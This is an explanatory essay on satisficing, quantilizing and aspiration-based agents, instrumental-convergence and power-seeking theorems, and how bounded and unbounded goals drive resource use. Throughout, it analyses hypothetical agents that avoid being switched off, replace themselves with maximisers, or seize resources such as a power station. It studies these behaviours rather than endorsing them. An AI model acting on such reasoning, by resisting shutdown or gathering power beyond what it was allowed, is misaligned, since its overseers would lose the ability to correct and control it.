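Another reply is to give the agent a rule for choosing among the plans that pass its threshold. Armstrong agrees that a satisficer needs a tie-breaker, because it is indifferent among all acceptable plans. An arbitrary choice may not be safe, and theorems about satisficers and power suggest that harmful plans may be common among the acceptable ones. If the agent prefers the fastest plan, it becomes a maximiser of speed. Preferring the plan with the fewest side effects seems better, but as LessWrong points out, an agent that minimises its side effects is searching for extremes again, and this search could exploit even a subtle flaw in its measure of side effects.

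One reader suggested that a satisficer should favour plans that keep it above the threshold later. Armstrong had tried to define such an agent but couldn't get it to work. If its expected utility must never fall below the threshold, the agent can comply by blinding itself or turning itself off once it gets there, because no new information can then lower its estimate.

### A ceiling on the expected result

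A satisficer accepts a maximising successor because its threshold sets no upper limit on expected utility. In 2017 Armstrong proposed a doubly bounded satisficer, which accepts a plan only if the expected utility is neither too low nor too high. A comment on his earlier post describes a similar agent, which scores 1 if the expected number of clips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. This agent has a reason not to become a maximiser, because it would then expect far more than 11 clips and score 0. Releasing a self-copying factory would also score 0, provided the agent foresees what the factory will do.

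The rule guarantees only that the expected number of clips, as the agent estimates it, lies within the band. A plan could have a one in 100 billion chance of releasing a factory that would make a trillion clips, and otherwise do nothing. The expected number is 10, so the plan passes, even though the possible outcomes are no clips and a catastrophe. The ceiling also applies only to clips. A helper that makes ten clips and then covers a continent with cameras to guard them stays within the band.

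Aspiration-based agents extend this idea to several quantities and to decisions that unfold over time. SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, develops them as an alternative to maximisers. LessWrong's *Satisficer* lists a first post on the approach from October 2023. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest technical account. The user chooses which quantities to track and specifies a set of acceptable expected totals, called the aspiration set. One example is an order for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The agent has to bring the expected totals into the aspiration set, and once they are inside it has no reason to push any of them higher or lower.

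It does this by working out which expected totals are still achievable and setting a suitable aspiration for each later state. In the game show, before the toss, the contestant can achieve any expected total from 8.5 to 9, depending on how she would answer the host. Suppose she aspires to 8.75, halfway along this range. Her aspiration after winning is then 9.5, halfway between the prizes of 9 and 10, so she takes each with probability one half. Her overall expectation is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9.5 = 8.75. If she instead aspires to 9 before the toss, her aspiration after winning is 10, and she refuses the first prize without rewriting herself. An ordinary satisficer accepts the 9 because it applies the same target after the toss as before it.

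The algorithm of Dima and colleagues starts from *d* + 1 reference policies, where *d* is the number of quantities and each policy is a rule for what to do in every state. The policies' expected totals form the corners of a shape (a triangle if there are two quantities) that overlaps the aspiration set, and the agent can achieve any point in the shape by mixing actions at random. At each step, the algorithm picks one action by any criterion the designer likes, and a few others that would shift the expected totals in different directions. It then gives the first action the highest probability that still keeps the average of the expected totals inside the aspiration set.

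The designer can use the free choice to make the agent more cautious. Dima and colleagues discuss using the agent's "disordering potential" as a criterion, which measures how unpredictable it could make the future if it tried to, or if it failed. They also consider how far the agent departs from a default policy, perhaps one learned from watching people. They advise against minimising any of these measures outright, since that would bring back the problems of maximisation. Instead, they suggest a random choice that makes low values more likely.

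The procedure can make a satisficer *less* like a maximiser over time. The agent starts out as a satisficer if its initial aspiration is to achieve at least some expected total, with no upper limit below the highest possible value. But the algorithm often shrinks the aspiration set when passing it on to later states, so the set may come to exclude the highest value. This is the opposite of the change Armstrong predicted, although the agent in this model can't replace its own algorithm.

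The guarantee holds for any achievable aspiration, but only in a finite environment which the agent knows fully and in which it can never return to an earlier state. It also applies only to averages, so if the aspiration is exactly ten clips and the only machines make 6 and 16, the agent will use the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, and never make ten. Dima and colleagues offer two partial remedies. The agent can favour actions that reduce the variation in its totals, or the user can include the probabilities of particular events among the quantities. An instruction to keep the probability of making more than 11 clips below one in a million would rule out a one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing the factory, but not the chance of one in 100 billion. The user also has to think of each such event in advance.

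In another exchange under Armstrong's post, a reader hoped that an agent with hundreds of thresholds would be safer, because a plan that keeps hundreds of things at an acceptable level is less likely to ruin something that nobody listed. Armstrong replied that several thresholds reduce to one, on the expected value of whichever surplus is smallest. This single test is stricter than checking each quantity's average separately. Suppose a coin toss leaves apples two above their target and oranges one below, or the reverse. Each averages half a unit above its target, but the smallest surplus is always −1. Neither version settles whether the agent would be safer, which depends on how closely the things on the list are tied to the things left off it.

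### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how far an agent may depart from behaviour that people already trust, without needing a list of things to protect. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. The designer supplies a base distribution D, which gives each action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their probabilities under D add up to a fraction *q*, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to D. With *q* = 0.1 it picks from the top tenth. With *q* = 1 it imitates D, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions that D allows.

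Since the agent rescales a fraction *q* of the probability to a total of 1, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action *a*, and c(a) ≥ 0 is a harm that the utility function leaves out, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, so Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution for *q* = 0.1, and at most a hundred times for *q* = 0.01. These limits hold even if nobody knows what the harm is. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the ways a person might fill a paperclip order is disastrous and also scores highest. A maximiser always picks it, while a 0.1-quantilizer picks it one time in 1,000 and a 0.01-quantilizer one time in 100.

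Taylor also proved that if the designer knows only that the base distribution's expected harm is small, no other strategy does better against the worst harm consistent with that knowledge. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates both theorems and shows that they depend on a limit to the hidden *benefits* of an action. Suppose half of the base actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100. The average is zero, so the base distribution looks safe. But if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 picks only harmful actions. When hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

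Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks, giving each agent a flawed version of the score that mattered. In one, the agent had to make a one-legged robot hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and the maximising agent leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the designer wanted a high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring examples of human play.

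Carey's quantilizers beat the maximising agents on all three tasks. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at driving a car out of a valley. Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee. The theorems assume that the agent samples exactly from the top fraction of D, but Carey's agents could only approximate this from examples. The top 1% of the 380 pinball games would be about four games, which may be too few to learn from.

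Choosing *q* is also a problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the base distribution to a heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe. Lowering *q* seems to improve performance but raises the risk, and the failure may come suddenly. In the paperclip example, a designer who lowers *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 will probably see only better results, but at 0.0001 the agent picks the disaster every time.

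MIRI lists repeated decisions as another weakness. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions separately with *q* = 0.1, each step can be ten times as likely as under D, so a particular sequence of ten can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. Quantilizing over whole plans brings the factor back to ten, but the designer then needs a trusted distribution over whole plans. A quantilizer may also fail to achieve results that are very rare under D, even if people want them. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than a practical one. In a discussion hosted by Forethought, a proponent of risk-averse AI says that how to train such an AI is an open problem.

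Sources disagree on whether a quantilizer stays a quantilizer. MIRI argues that it can avoid the problem Armstrong describes, because handing over to a maximiser is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If a person would build a maximiser only one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. The two claims are compatible, because the quantilizer's restraint comes from how rare building a maximiser is in the base distribution, not from a preference for remaining as it is. If that distribution describes engineers who routinely write maximising software for their work, the agent may well do the same.

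## Do bounded goals also give an agent reason to gather power?

In the cases so far, agents with limited goals expanded because they doubted their success or because expansion was one acceptable plan among others. A more general argument is that nearly every goal gives an agent reason to gather power, because money, energy and continued existence help achieve almost any goal.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that advanced AI systems will have drives to protect themselves, to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. Omohundro defines a drive as a tendency that is present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, so there can be exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible (LessWrong Wiki, *Basic AI drives*). Bostrom (2012) states the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis: sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range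 of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help with most final goals.

Neither version requires the final goal to be open-ended, but some later summaries do. *Instrumental convergence* (2020), a reposted encyclopedia article, limits the tendency to agents whose ultimate goals are "themselves unbounded". Yet in its example, a computer turns the Earth into a giant computer to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture. A proof would complete that goal. The computer has reason to gather hardware because it is far from finishing. Once it had the proof, only doubt about the proof could give it a reason to gather more.

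### Counting the outcomes that stay open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the thesis into mathematics. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the value that an optimal agent could attain from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

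Here γ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient. V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state *s*. R(s) is the reward for starting in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't affect it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, and E averages over the reward functions.

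Suppose a machine can let its owner switch it off for good, or it can stay on and then settle permanently into making clips, staples or pins. Suppose also that each of these four final outcomes has a random value between 0 and 1. The off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random value. Staying on lets the machine pick the best of three outcomes, which is worth 3/4 on average. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so staying on leads to the best one three times in four.

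The three-in-four figure doesn't depend on how the values are spread between 0 and 1. Four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Being off has the highest value in 6 of them, and an outcome reached by staying on has it in the other 18. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves more generally that if one set of outcomes contains *n* copies of another, at least n/(n + 1) of the rearrangements of values favour the larger set or leave the two tied. The earlier paper had proved this only for at least half of the rearrangements.

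All the goals in this example are bounded, since no outcome is worth more than 1. Turner and colleagues define power only for bounded rewards. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes a finite set of outcomes, so every utility function has a highest value. The formal case for instrumental convergence therefore never depended on unbounded goals.

If an outcome can only meet a goal fully or not at all, the effect is weaker but not reversed, because outcomes can tie. If each of the four outcomes has an even chance of satisfying the machine, staying on is better in 7 cases out of 16, being off is better in 1, and the machine is indifferent in the other 8. If each outcome has a 90% chance of satisfying it, the machine is indifferent in about 90% of cases, has a reason to stay on in about 10%, and has a reason to be off in fewer than 0.1%.

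### Agents that settle for good enough

Satisficing doesn't remove the bias. Turner and Tadepalli simplify the video game Pac-Man to three outcomes: a ghost kills the player, or the player survives to eat a cherry or an apple. They assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in all six possible orders. Their satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. In two of the orders death is worth 0, so the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death and one fruit both meet the threshold, and it picks each half the time, so no order makes it favour death. Over all six orders, it survives two-thirds of the time, as often as a maximiser does.

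In the machine example, a satisficer that picks at random among good-enough outcomes stays on three times in four, whatever its threshold, provided at least one outcome meets it. The choice depends only on the outcomes' values, and because these are random, each outcome is equally likely to be chosen. An agent that chose the worst outcome would also stay on three times in four. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for several other rules, including quantilizing, but their quantilizer starts from a base distribution in which every option is equally likely. If the designer instead copies the base distribution from people who normally let the owner switch the machine off, the options are no longer equally likely and the proof doesn't apply.

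What the satisficer chooses between also matters. Suppose it looks only at its first move, accepts any move that could lead to a good-enough outcome, and picks among those at random.

| How many of the four outcomes are good enough | Chance of staying on, choosing among outcomes | Chance of staying on, choosing among first moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 5/8 |
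| 4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Low standards therefore do reduce the bias in this second kind of satisficer, and they remove it when everything is good enough.

The agent must also be able to reach the extra outcomes. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the first room contains a key, but an agent must leave the room to find a sword. If a capable explorer stays because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards will send it after the sword. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the room, so swapping the rewards doesn't make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will make agents easier to redirect by changing their rewards, and so more likely to seek power under most reward settings.

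### Patience and endings

Power usually takes time to become useful. If the discount factor γ is 0, the agent chooses based only on the reward of the next state. With random rewards, a next state that leads to many outcomes is then no more likely to be the best choice than one that leads to a single outcome.

A delay can even reverse the bias towards staying on. Suppose the off state delivers its value at once, but staying on requires years of construction, with no value of its own, before the machine can settle into one of its three outcomes. If discounting reduces the value of those outcomes to a fraction *f*, the chance that staying on is better falls from 3/4 to 3f/4. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that chance falls to one half with a delay of a little over eight years, and with a longer delay being off is better for most goals. At 1% a year, it takes about 41 years. An agent with a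 dated order has a stricter limit, because it can't use power that arrives after the date.

For an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future, a finite delay doesn't change the average. Turner and colleagues prove that such an agent tends not to settle permanently in any particular state if it could settle in at least two others instead. It may still pass through that state if it can leave again, as when a robot idles in the middle of a room. But it can't leave the off state, so for most reward functions the best policy avoids being switched off.

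"Most" here again means most rearrangements of the rewards, including those that move a high reward away from the off state. A designer can choose rewards that make the off state attractive, as all-negative rewards did for the agents Martin and colleagues studied.

Seeking power can also lead an agent away from its goal. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which an agent can move to a state with a power of 3/4 or to one with a power of 2/3. Moving to the state with more power is optimal only a third of the time.

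### Do the theorems describe real agents?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on the values it has, and an agent with rearranged values is a different agent. If a machine values being off at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will let its owner switch it off, even though most rearrangements of those numbers would make it resist. The number of rearrangements that lead to resistance is evidence about a real system only if training could have produced the rearranged values about as easily. Turner and colleagues accept part of this, noting that designers try to specify good rewards, which makes some arrangements more likely than others. But they think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

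Tarsney uses random utility functions to represent ignorance of an agent's final goals, so the three-in-four figure is only a starting estimate for an agent about which we know nothing else. Evidence about the goals that training produces should then replace that estimate.

But even as a starting estimate, the figure depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. In the machine example, nine such states would be enough to reverse the result. Nine of the twelve final outcomes would then be in Dreamland, so the best outcome would be there three times in four. If agents really would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if agents would treat all nine states as more or less the same, counting states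 is a poor guide to what they will do.

The second possibility is more plausible. A machine that cares about clips has no reason to prefer one way of counting sheep to another, so the nine states should count as one. But a machine that cares only about its owner's income may be just as indifferent between clips, staples and pins when they sell equally well. The comparison depends on how many differences matter to the agent's goal. For a goal about the outside world, staying on probably offers more such differences than being off, but that is a judgement about likely goals and doesn't follow from the theorems.

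Keeping options open is also different from taking resources from others. The machine in the example keeps three outcomes open by staying on, and the calculation doesn't require it to seize its owner's factory. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but say they don't yet formally understand when this happens. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that agents with randomly selected desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options, but argues that disempowering people might close options off, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

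Gallow's point is strongest for options that depend on other people's cooperation. It is weaker for options that depend on steel or electricity, because two agents can't use the same ton of steel, and someone who controls the electricity supply may be able to switch the machine off.

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that nation-states may seek power without destroying all their competitors if they give even modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

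These replies depend on the agent also caring about something that weighs against gaining power. That concern can be weaker when the main goal is bounded. An agent that is almost sure of filling its only order has so little to gain from more power that even slight concern for other people could outweigh it. If an agent values each extra clip as much as the first, the concern has to grow with the number of clips at stake to outweigh the gain.

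### How much power is worth having?

Tarsney's results help show what difference a limit makes. He describes an agent's position by the probabilities the agent could give each final outcome. In his simplest sense of power, one position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same options and at least one more. Surviving usually leaves an agent more powerful than dying would, because a living agent can do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its death. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

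A more demanding definition of power requires the stronger position to extend the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals will almost surely choose such a position, and will run some risk to get it if the risk is small enough. The condition fails for an agent that is already certain to achieve its goal, because more power can't raise its chance of success, but it can still hold for an agent that is only 99.9% sure.

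The largest risk an agent will accept shows how much the power is worth to it. Suppose a bid for power either succeeds or leaves the agent with nothing, an outcome worth 0. If the agent's prospects are worth V₀ now and would be worth V₁ with the extra power, it will accept any risk of failure below 1 − V₀/V₁.

| Goal | Value now (V₀) | Value with more power (V₁) | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
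| Plain count | a million | a trillion | 99.9999% |
| Levelling curve, n/(n + 1,000), with the same numbers of clips | 0.999 | almost 1 | 0.1% |
| One order, almost certain already | 0.999 | almost 1 | 0.1% |
| One order, mostly out of reach | 0.01 | 0.9 | 98.9% |

An agent with the levelling curve can never complete its goal, yet it is as cautious as one with an order that is almost certain to succeed. The agent in the last row has a completable goal, yet it is nearly as reckless as the one with the plain count. The computer working on the Riemann hypothesis may be in the same position. So a bounded agent is more cautious the closer it already is to the limit of its utility. An agent with the plain count doesn't become more cautious as it makes more clips. If it had a trillion clips and saw a way to make a million times as many, it would accept the same 99.9999% risk again.

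When power carries no risk or other downside, all four agents will take it. Tarsney points out that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing its goals, which limits what instrumental convergence can predict. He thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A limit in the goal may also restrain these agents least. Suppose that seizing a power station would guarantee that an agent fills its order, except for a one-in-10,000 risk of losing everything. An agent that is already 99.9% sure of success will seize the station, because that raises its chance to 99.99%, unless it counts some other downside.

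## How much does each kind of goal consume over the long run?

An agent with reason to gather resources may use only a few, or use many only briefly. How much it uses over centuries depends on whether its goal has a satiation point, the amount beyond which more adds nothing to its utility, and on how heavily it discounts the future. The simplest case is a single agent with no rivals, since it never has to hurry or defend itself.

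### Targets that grow

Suppose a paperclip maker has to raise its output by 3% every year. Each year's goal is completable, since clips beyond that year's target add nothing. But each target starts from the previous year's output, so output grows by a factor of about 19 in a century and nearly 7 trillion in a millennium. If the maker starts with a million one-gram clips, which weigh one ton, then after about 1,700 years a single year's clips would weigh as much as the Earth. An agent that made a million clips every year would have used about 1,700 tons of metal by then.

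The growing target imposes some restraint, since an agent that could expand by 10% a year has no reason to exceed 3%. But a lower rate only postpones the problem, because even at 1% a year, output would still reach the weight of the Earth after about 5,000 years.

A target set in money might need less metal than a target number of clips, because the agent could make each clip more valuable instead of making more clips. Growth without extra material has limits too, at least in computing. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes a physical argument that no civilisation could sustain Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, for more than 600 years.

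### Saving until there is enough

Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) works out how much of its income a nation should save. The nation lasts forever, its population stays the same, and no war or earthquake destroys its savings. It doesn't discount later enjoyment, and Ramsey calls such discounting "ethically indefensible". More capital brings more enjoyment up to a maximum, which he calls Bliss. The nation either reaches Bliss or keeps getting closer to it. Ramsey dismisses the possibility of unlimited enjoyment, so his model doesn't cover an agent whose utility is simply the number of clips.

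Leaving out the burden of labour, his rule is

saving × marginal utility of consumption = Bliss − present enjoyment,

where marginal utility is the utility that one more pound of spending would add. Ramsey credits the economist John Maynard Keynes with a short proof. Suppose the nation saves £z this year. If it spends one pound more and saves one pound less, it gains the marginal utility of that pound, but it falls behind by 1/z of a year, and its whole approach to Bliss comes that much later. The delay costs 1/z of the difference between a year at Bliss and a year at the present level. At the best rate of saving, this loss equals the gain.

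Ramsey illustrates the rule with a family whose enjoyment is 3 if it spends £200 a year, 5 if it spends £500, and 8, or Bliss, if it spends £5,000. With an income of £500, it should spend about £200 and save £300. At that level of spending, another pound adds about 1/60 of a unit of enjoyment, and 300 × 1/60 = 5, which is the difference between 3 and 8. Ramsey admits that £300 is far more than anyone would normally recommend saving. The family saves so much because it gives up enjoyment for a limited time and gets the benefit forever.

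The family saves less as its spending approaches the satiation point. If marginal utility falls linearly to zero at £5,000, then under the rule the family saves half the gap between its spending and £5,000. It saves £500 when it spends £4,000, and £50 when it spends £4,900. At Bliss it saves nothing, and its total consumption keeps growing by a constant £5,000 a year.

A paperclip maker saves by building machines instead of clips. This is restraint only in the economic sense, because the machines also use steel.

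If the agent can approach Bliss but never reach it, the saving may never end. Suppose each year's utility follows the levelling curve x/(x + k), where *x* is now the number of clips made that year. Bliss is 1, the shortfall is k/(x + k), and the marginal utility is k/(x + k)². Ramsey's rule then gives

saving = x + k.

This agent always puts more material into new machines than into clips. Its utility in any year has a ceiling of 1, but here too the agent never reaches the ceiling and doesn't stop. Its output grows without limit, eventually at half the rate of return on its machines.

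### Return, discount rate and curvature

Ramsey also considers a nation that discounts later enjoyment. Let *r* be the yearly return on savings and ρ the discount rate. A unit saved this year becomes 1 + r units next year, but the agent values next year's utility less, by a factor of 1 + ρ. It does best to shift consumption into the future until marginal utility falls by about r − ρ each year. If every 1% rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by η%, then

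growth of consumption = (r − ρ)/η.

With a higher η, the value the agent places on extra consumption falls faster as its consumption rises. The table uses a return of 5% and a discount rate of 1%, and assumes all the agent's income comes from its capital.

| η | Growth of consumption | Increase over a century | Share of income saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% a year | 50-fold | 80% |
| 2 | 2% a year | 7-fold | 40% |
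| 4 | 1% a year | 2.7-fold | 20% |

None of these agents has a satiation point, so they differ only in how fast they expand, which depends as much on patience as on curvature. If the discount rate rises to 5%, all three stop growing. If the discount rate exceeds the return, Ramsey finds that consumption falls towards bare subsistence while the agent uses up its capital and borrows what it can. An impatient agent with an open-ended goal may therefore consume a lot early on and very little afterwards.

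With linear utility, as in the plain count, η is zero and the formula gives no answer. Every clip is worth as much as the one before, so while the return exceeds the discount rate, the agent always does better by building another machine and making clips later. If it lived forever and always earned such a return, it would reinvest everything and never make a clip. An agent would start making clips only if returns fell or it had a deadline.

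A deadline makes the plan easy to calculate. Suppose the agent starts with 1,000 machines, and each can either make one clip a year or spend twenty years building another machine, so the fleet can grow continuously at 5% a year. If the goal is to make as many clips as possible within a century, counting later clips as much as earlier ones, the agent should build only machines for 80 years and make only clips for the last 20. This is because building a machine means forgoing 20 clips, which the new machine takes 20 years to make. The agent ends up with about 55,000 machines and 1.1 million clips, compared with 100,000 clips if it had made only clips from the start.

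An agent that starts with the same machines but has to make exactly a million clips as soon as possible builds more machines for 78 years, until it has 50,000, and finishes the clips after 98 years. For most of that time, an observer could hardly tell it apart from the other agent. Once it finishes, it has no more use for its machines, whereas the other agent would still be expanding if it had no deadline. If the agent making a million clips were in no hurry, it could make them with its original 1,000 machines in 1,000 years. So impatience can make an agent with a completable goal expand more, although it makes the agents in the table expand less.

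### The speed of light and the size of the universe

Exponential growth soon runs into physical limits. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) extends the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much power they can use. He puts humanity's present use at about 12 trillion watts. From there, steady growth would reach each level of his scale after the following times.

| Source of power | Watts | Years at 3% growth | Years at 1% growth |
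|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 330 | 980 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1,050 | 3,100 |
| All the starlight of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 1,900 | 5,700 |
| All the starlight in the part of the universe that people can still affect | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 2,600 | 7,800 |

The last two rows are impossible, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. If an agent spreads in every direction at a constant speed through evenly scattered matter, the amount it can reach grows with the cube of time. The yearly growth after *t* years is about 3/t, which is 3% after a century, 1% after three centuries and 0.1% after 3,000 years. An agent that aims for 3% yearly growth in resources must therefore fail within about a century of starting to expand this way, unless it begins with a large unused stock nearby. Travelling faster increases the amount of matter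 within reach but doesn't change these percentages. According to Ord, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light brings only a thousandth as much matter within reach as travelling at light speed.

The total available is also finite. In the standard model of cosmology, space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so nothing that leaves the Earth today can reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord estimates that the region within that distance contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from the Earth will pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars in total. These limits might not hold if the standard model is wrong about the acceleration.

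An agent that wants as many of the reachable galaxies as possible needn't hurry. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the total. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by even that fraction. Waiting a billion years would lose about 20% of the galaxies.

Reaching distant galaxies might require little energy. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes machines that copy themselves from local materials and would take Mercury apart in about 31 years to build a swarm of solar collectors. The swarm would launch two 15-ton probes towards each of 762 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light. If the collectors captured a third of the Sun's output, the launches would take six hours of sunlight. At half the speed of light the probes could reach 116 million galaxies,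 and at 99% about 4.1 billion.

These figures are for a self-copying payload of 30 grams. With a payload of 500 tons, launching the 80% fleet would take 11,400 years of the swarm's output. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their estimates of rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest part of the design, and say that ten times as much large dust could make it difficult to get beyond the nearest galaxies. But if these estimates are roughly right, an agent with an open-ended goal gives up very little by sending the probes.

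How much an agent with an unbounded goal values distant resources depends on its discount rate. Suppose an agent expands at light speed and makes paperclips each year in proportion to the volume it has reached. At a discount rate of 1% per year, about 99% of the total value comes from the first thousand years. Other galaxies, which it would reach much later, are then worth almost nothing to it, even if its goal is unbounded. Without discounting, nearly all the value lies in the distant future.

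A bounded goal can also give an agent a reason to spread out. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that a civilisation around a few stars could fall victim to a nearby supernova, and that some groups might expand to forestall rivals. An agent that must preserve a small stock of clips forever might keep copies in several galaxies for safety. It would need only a tiny amount of material in each galaxy, but it would still have to travel there. Even then, it might not be able to preserve the clips forever, since *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* concludes that no civilisation can survive indefinitely in an accelerating universe.

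### One open-ended preference among many

Few agents want only one thing, and an agent whose goals are mostly limited may still always have a use for more resources. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page from the supplement to their book. A person's desire for oxygen is easy to satisfy, but a person who also wants to make the world better can always use more resources. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to be numerous and messy, and conclude that at least one will probably be hard or impossible to satisfy fully. That goal would give the AI a use for all the resources its other goals don't need.

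The strength of a preference is a poor guide to how much it will consume. Suppose an agent has ten capped preferences, each of which takes ten tons of material to satisfy and then adds 1 to the agent's utility. The agent also likes paperclips, but so weakly that each ton of them adds only a billionth. The first 100 tons go to the capped preferences. After that, only paperclips can add utility, so an agent with a billion tons turns the remaining 999,999,900 into paperclips, although these add only about a tenth as much utility as the first 100 tons did.

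An agent with a weak preference for more may still stop, because getting more can lower its utility by more than the extra amount raises it. If acquiring and working each extra ton lowers the agent's utility by two billionths, the agent stops at 100 tons. Risk has a similar effect. Suppose a bid for a million more tons of clips would add 0.001 units of utility if it worked and lose everything if it failed, including the 10 units the agent already has. The agent will turn it down if the chance of failure is above about 0.01%.

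As with the bids for power compared earlier, this caution lasts only if the preference is bounded. The agent would accept a 99% risk of losing everything for a trillion tons of clips, which would add 1,000 to its utility. If clips could never add more than 0.001 in total, the highest risk it would accept would stay at about 0.01%. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that one unsatisfied preference is enough to make an agent seek more resources when doing so involves no sacrifice or risk, but it may not be enough when there is some of either.

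Weak preferences could also protect people. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so an agent that controlled the whole output could leave the Earth its sunlight and lose very little. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that sparing humanity wouldn't take many resources, but they point out that it would take some, and an AI with no concern for people would have no reason to give them up. The sacrifice is also greatest at the start, when the Earth's resources are all the agent has. In their view, even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would probably begin by stripping the Earth, because that is the most direct way to reach the other systems.

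### Resources the goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens to the things an agent's goal leaves out. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but gives a robot an objective that covers only some of them. The attributes are subject to a shared constraint, such as limited time or material, so more of one eventually requires less of another.

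"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the robot's optimisation settles to a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a better score, so the state would not be final. The robot needn't dislike the missing attribute to run it down, because the objective gives that attribute no weight.

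Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the overall value is the sum of the four. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring the squares of the four levels to add up to no more than 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure.

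Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1, and diversity and well-being both start at 7, for a total of 16. If the system raises revenue and engagement equally, the total rises to 20 when all four are at 5. After that, diversity and well-being lose more than revenue and engagement gain. When diversity and well-being reach zero, the total is 14.1, less than at the start, even though the system's own score, revenue plus engagement, has risen steadily from 2 to 14.1. A designer who watched only the early gains would see no reason to stop the system.

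The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the person's loss can grow without limit. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough must make the world either impossible or very bad, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, when people value each extra unit of something less as they get more of it, while the resources needed to produce another unit don't fall toward zero.

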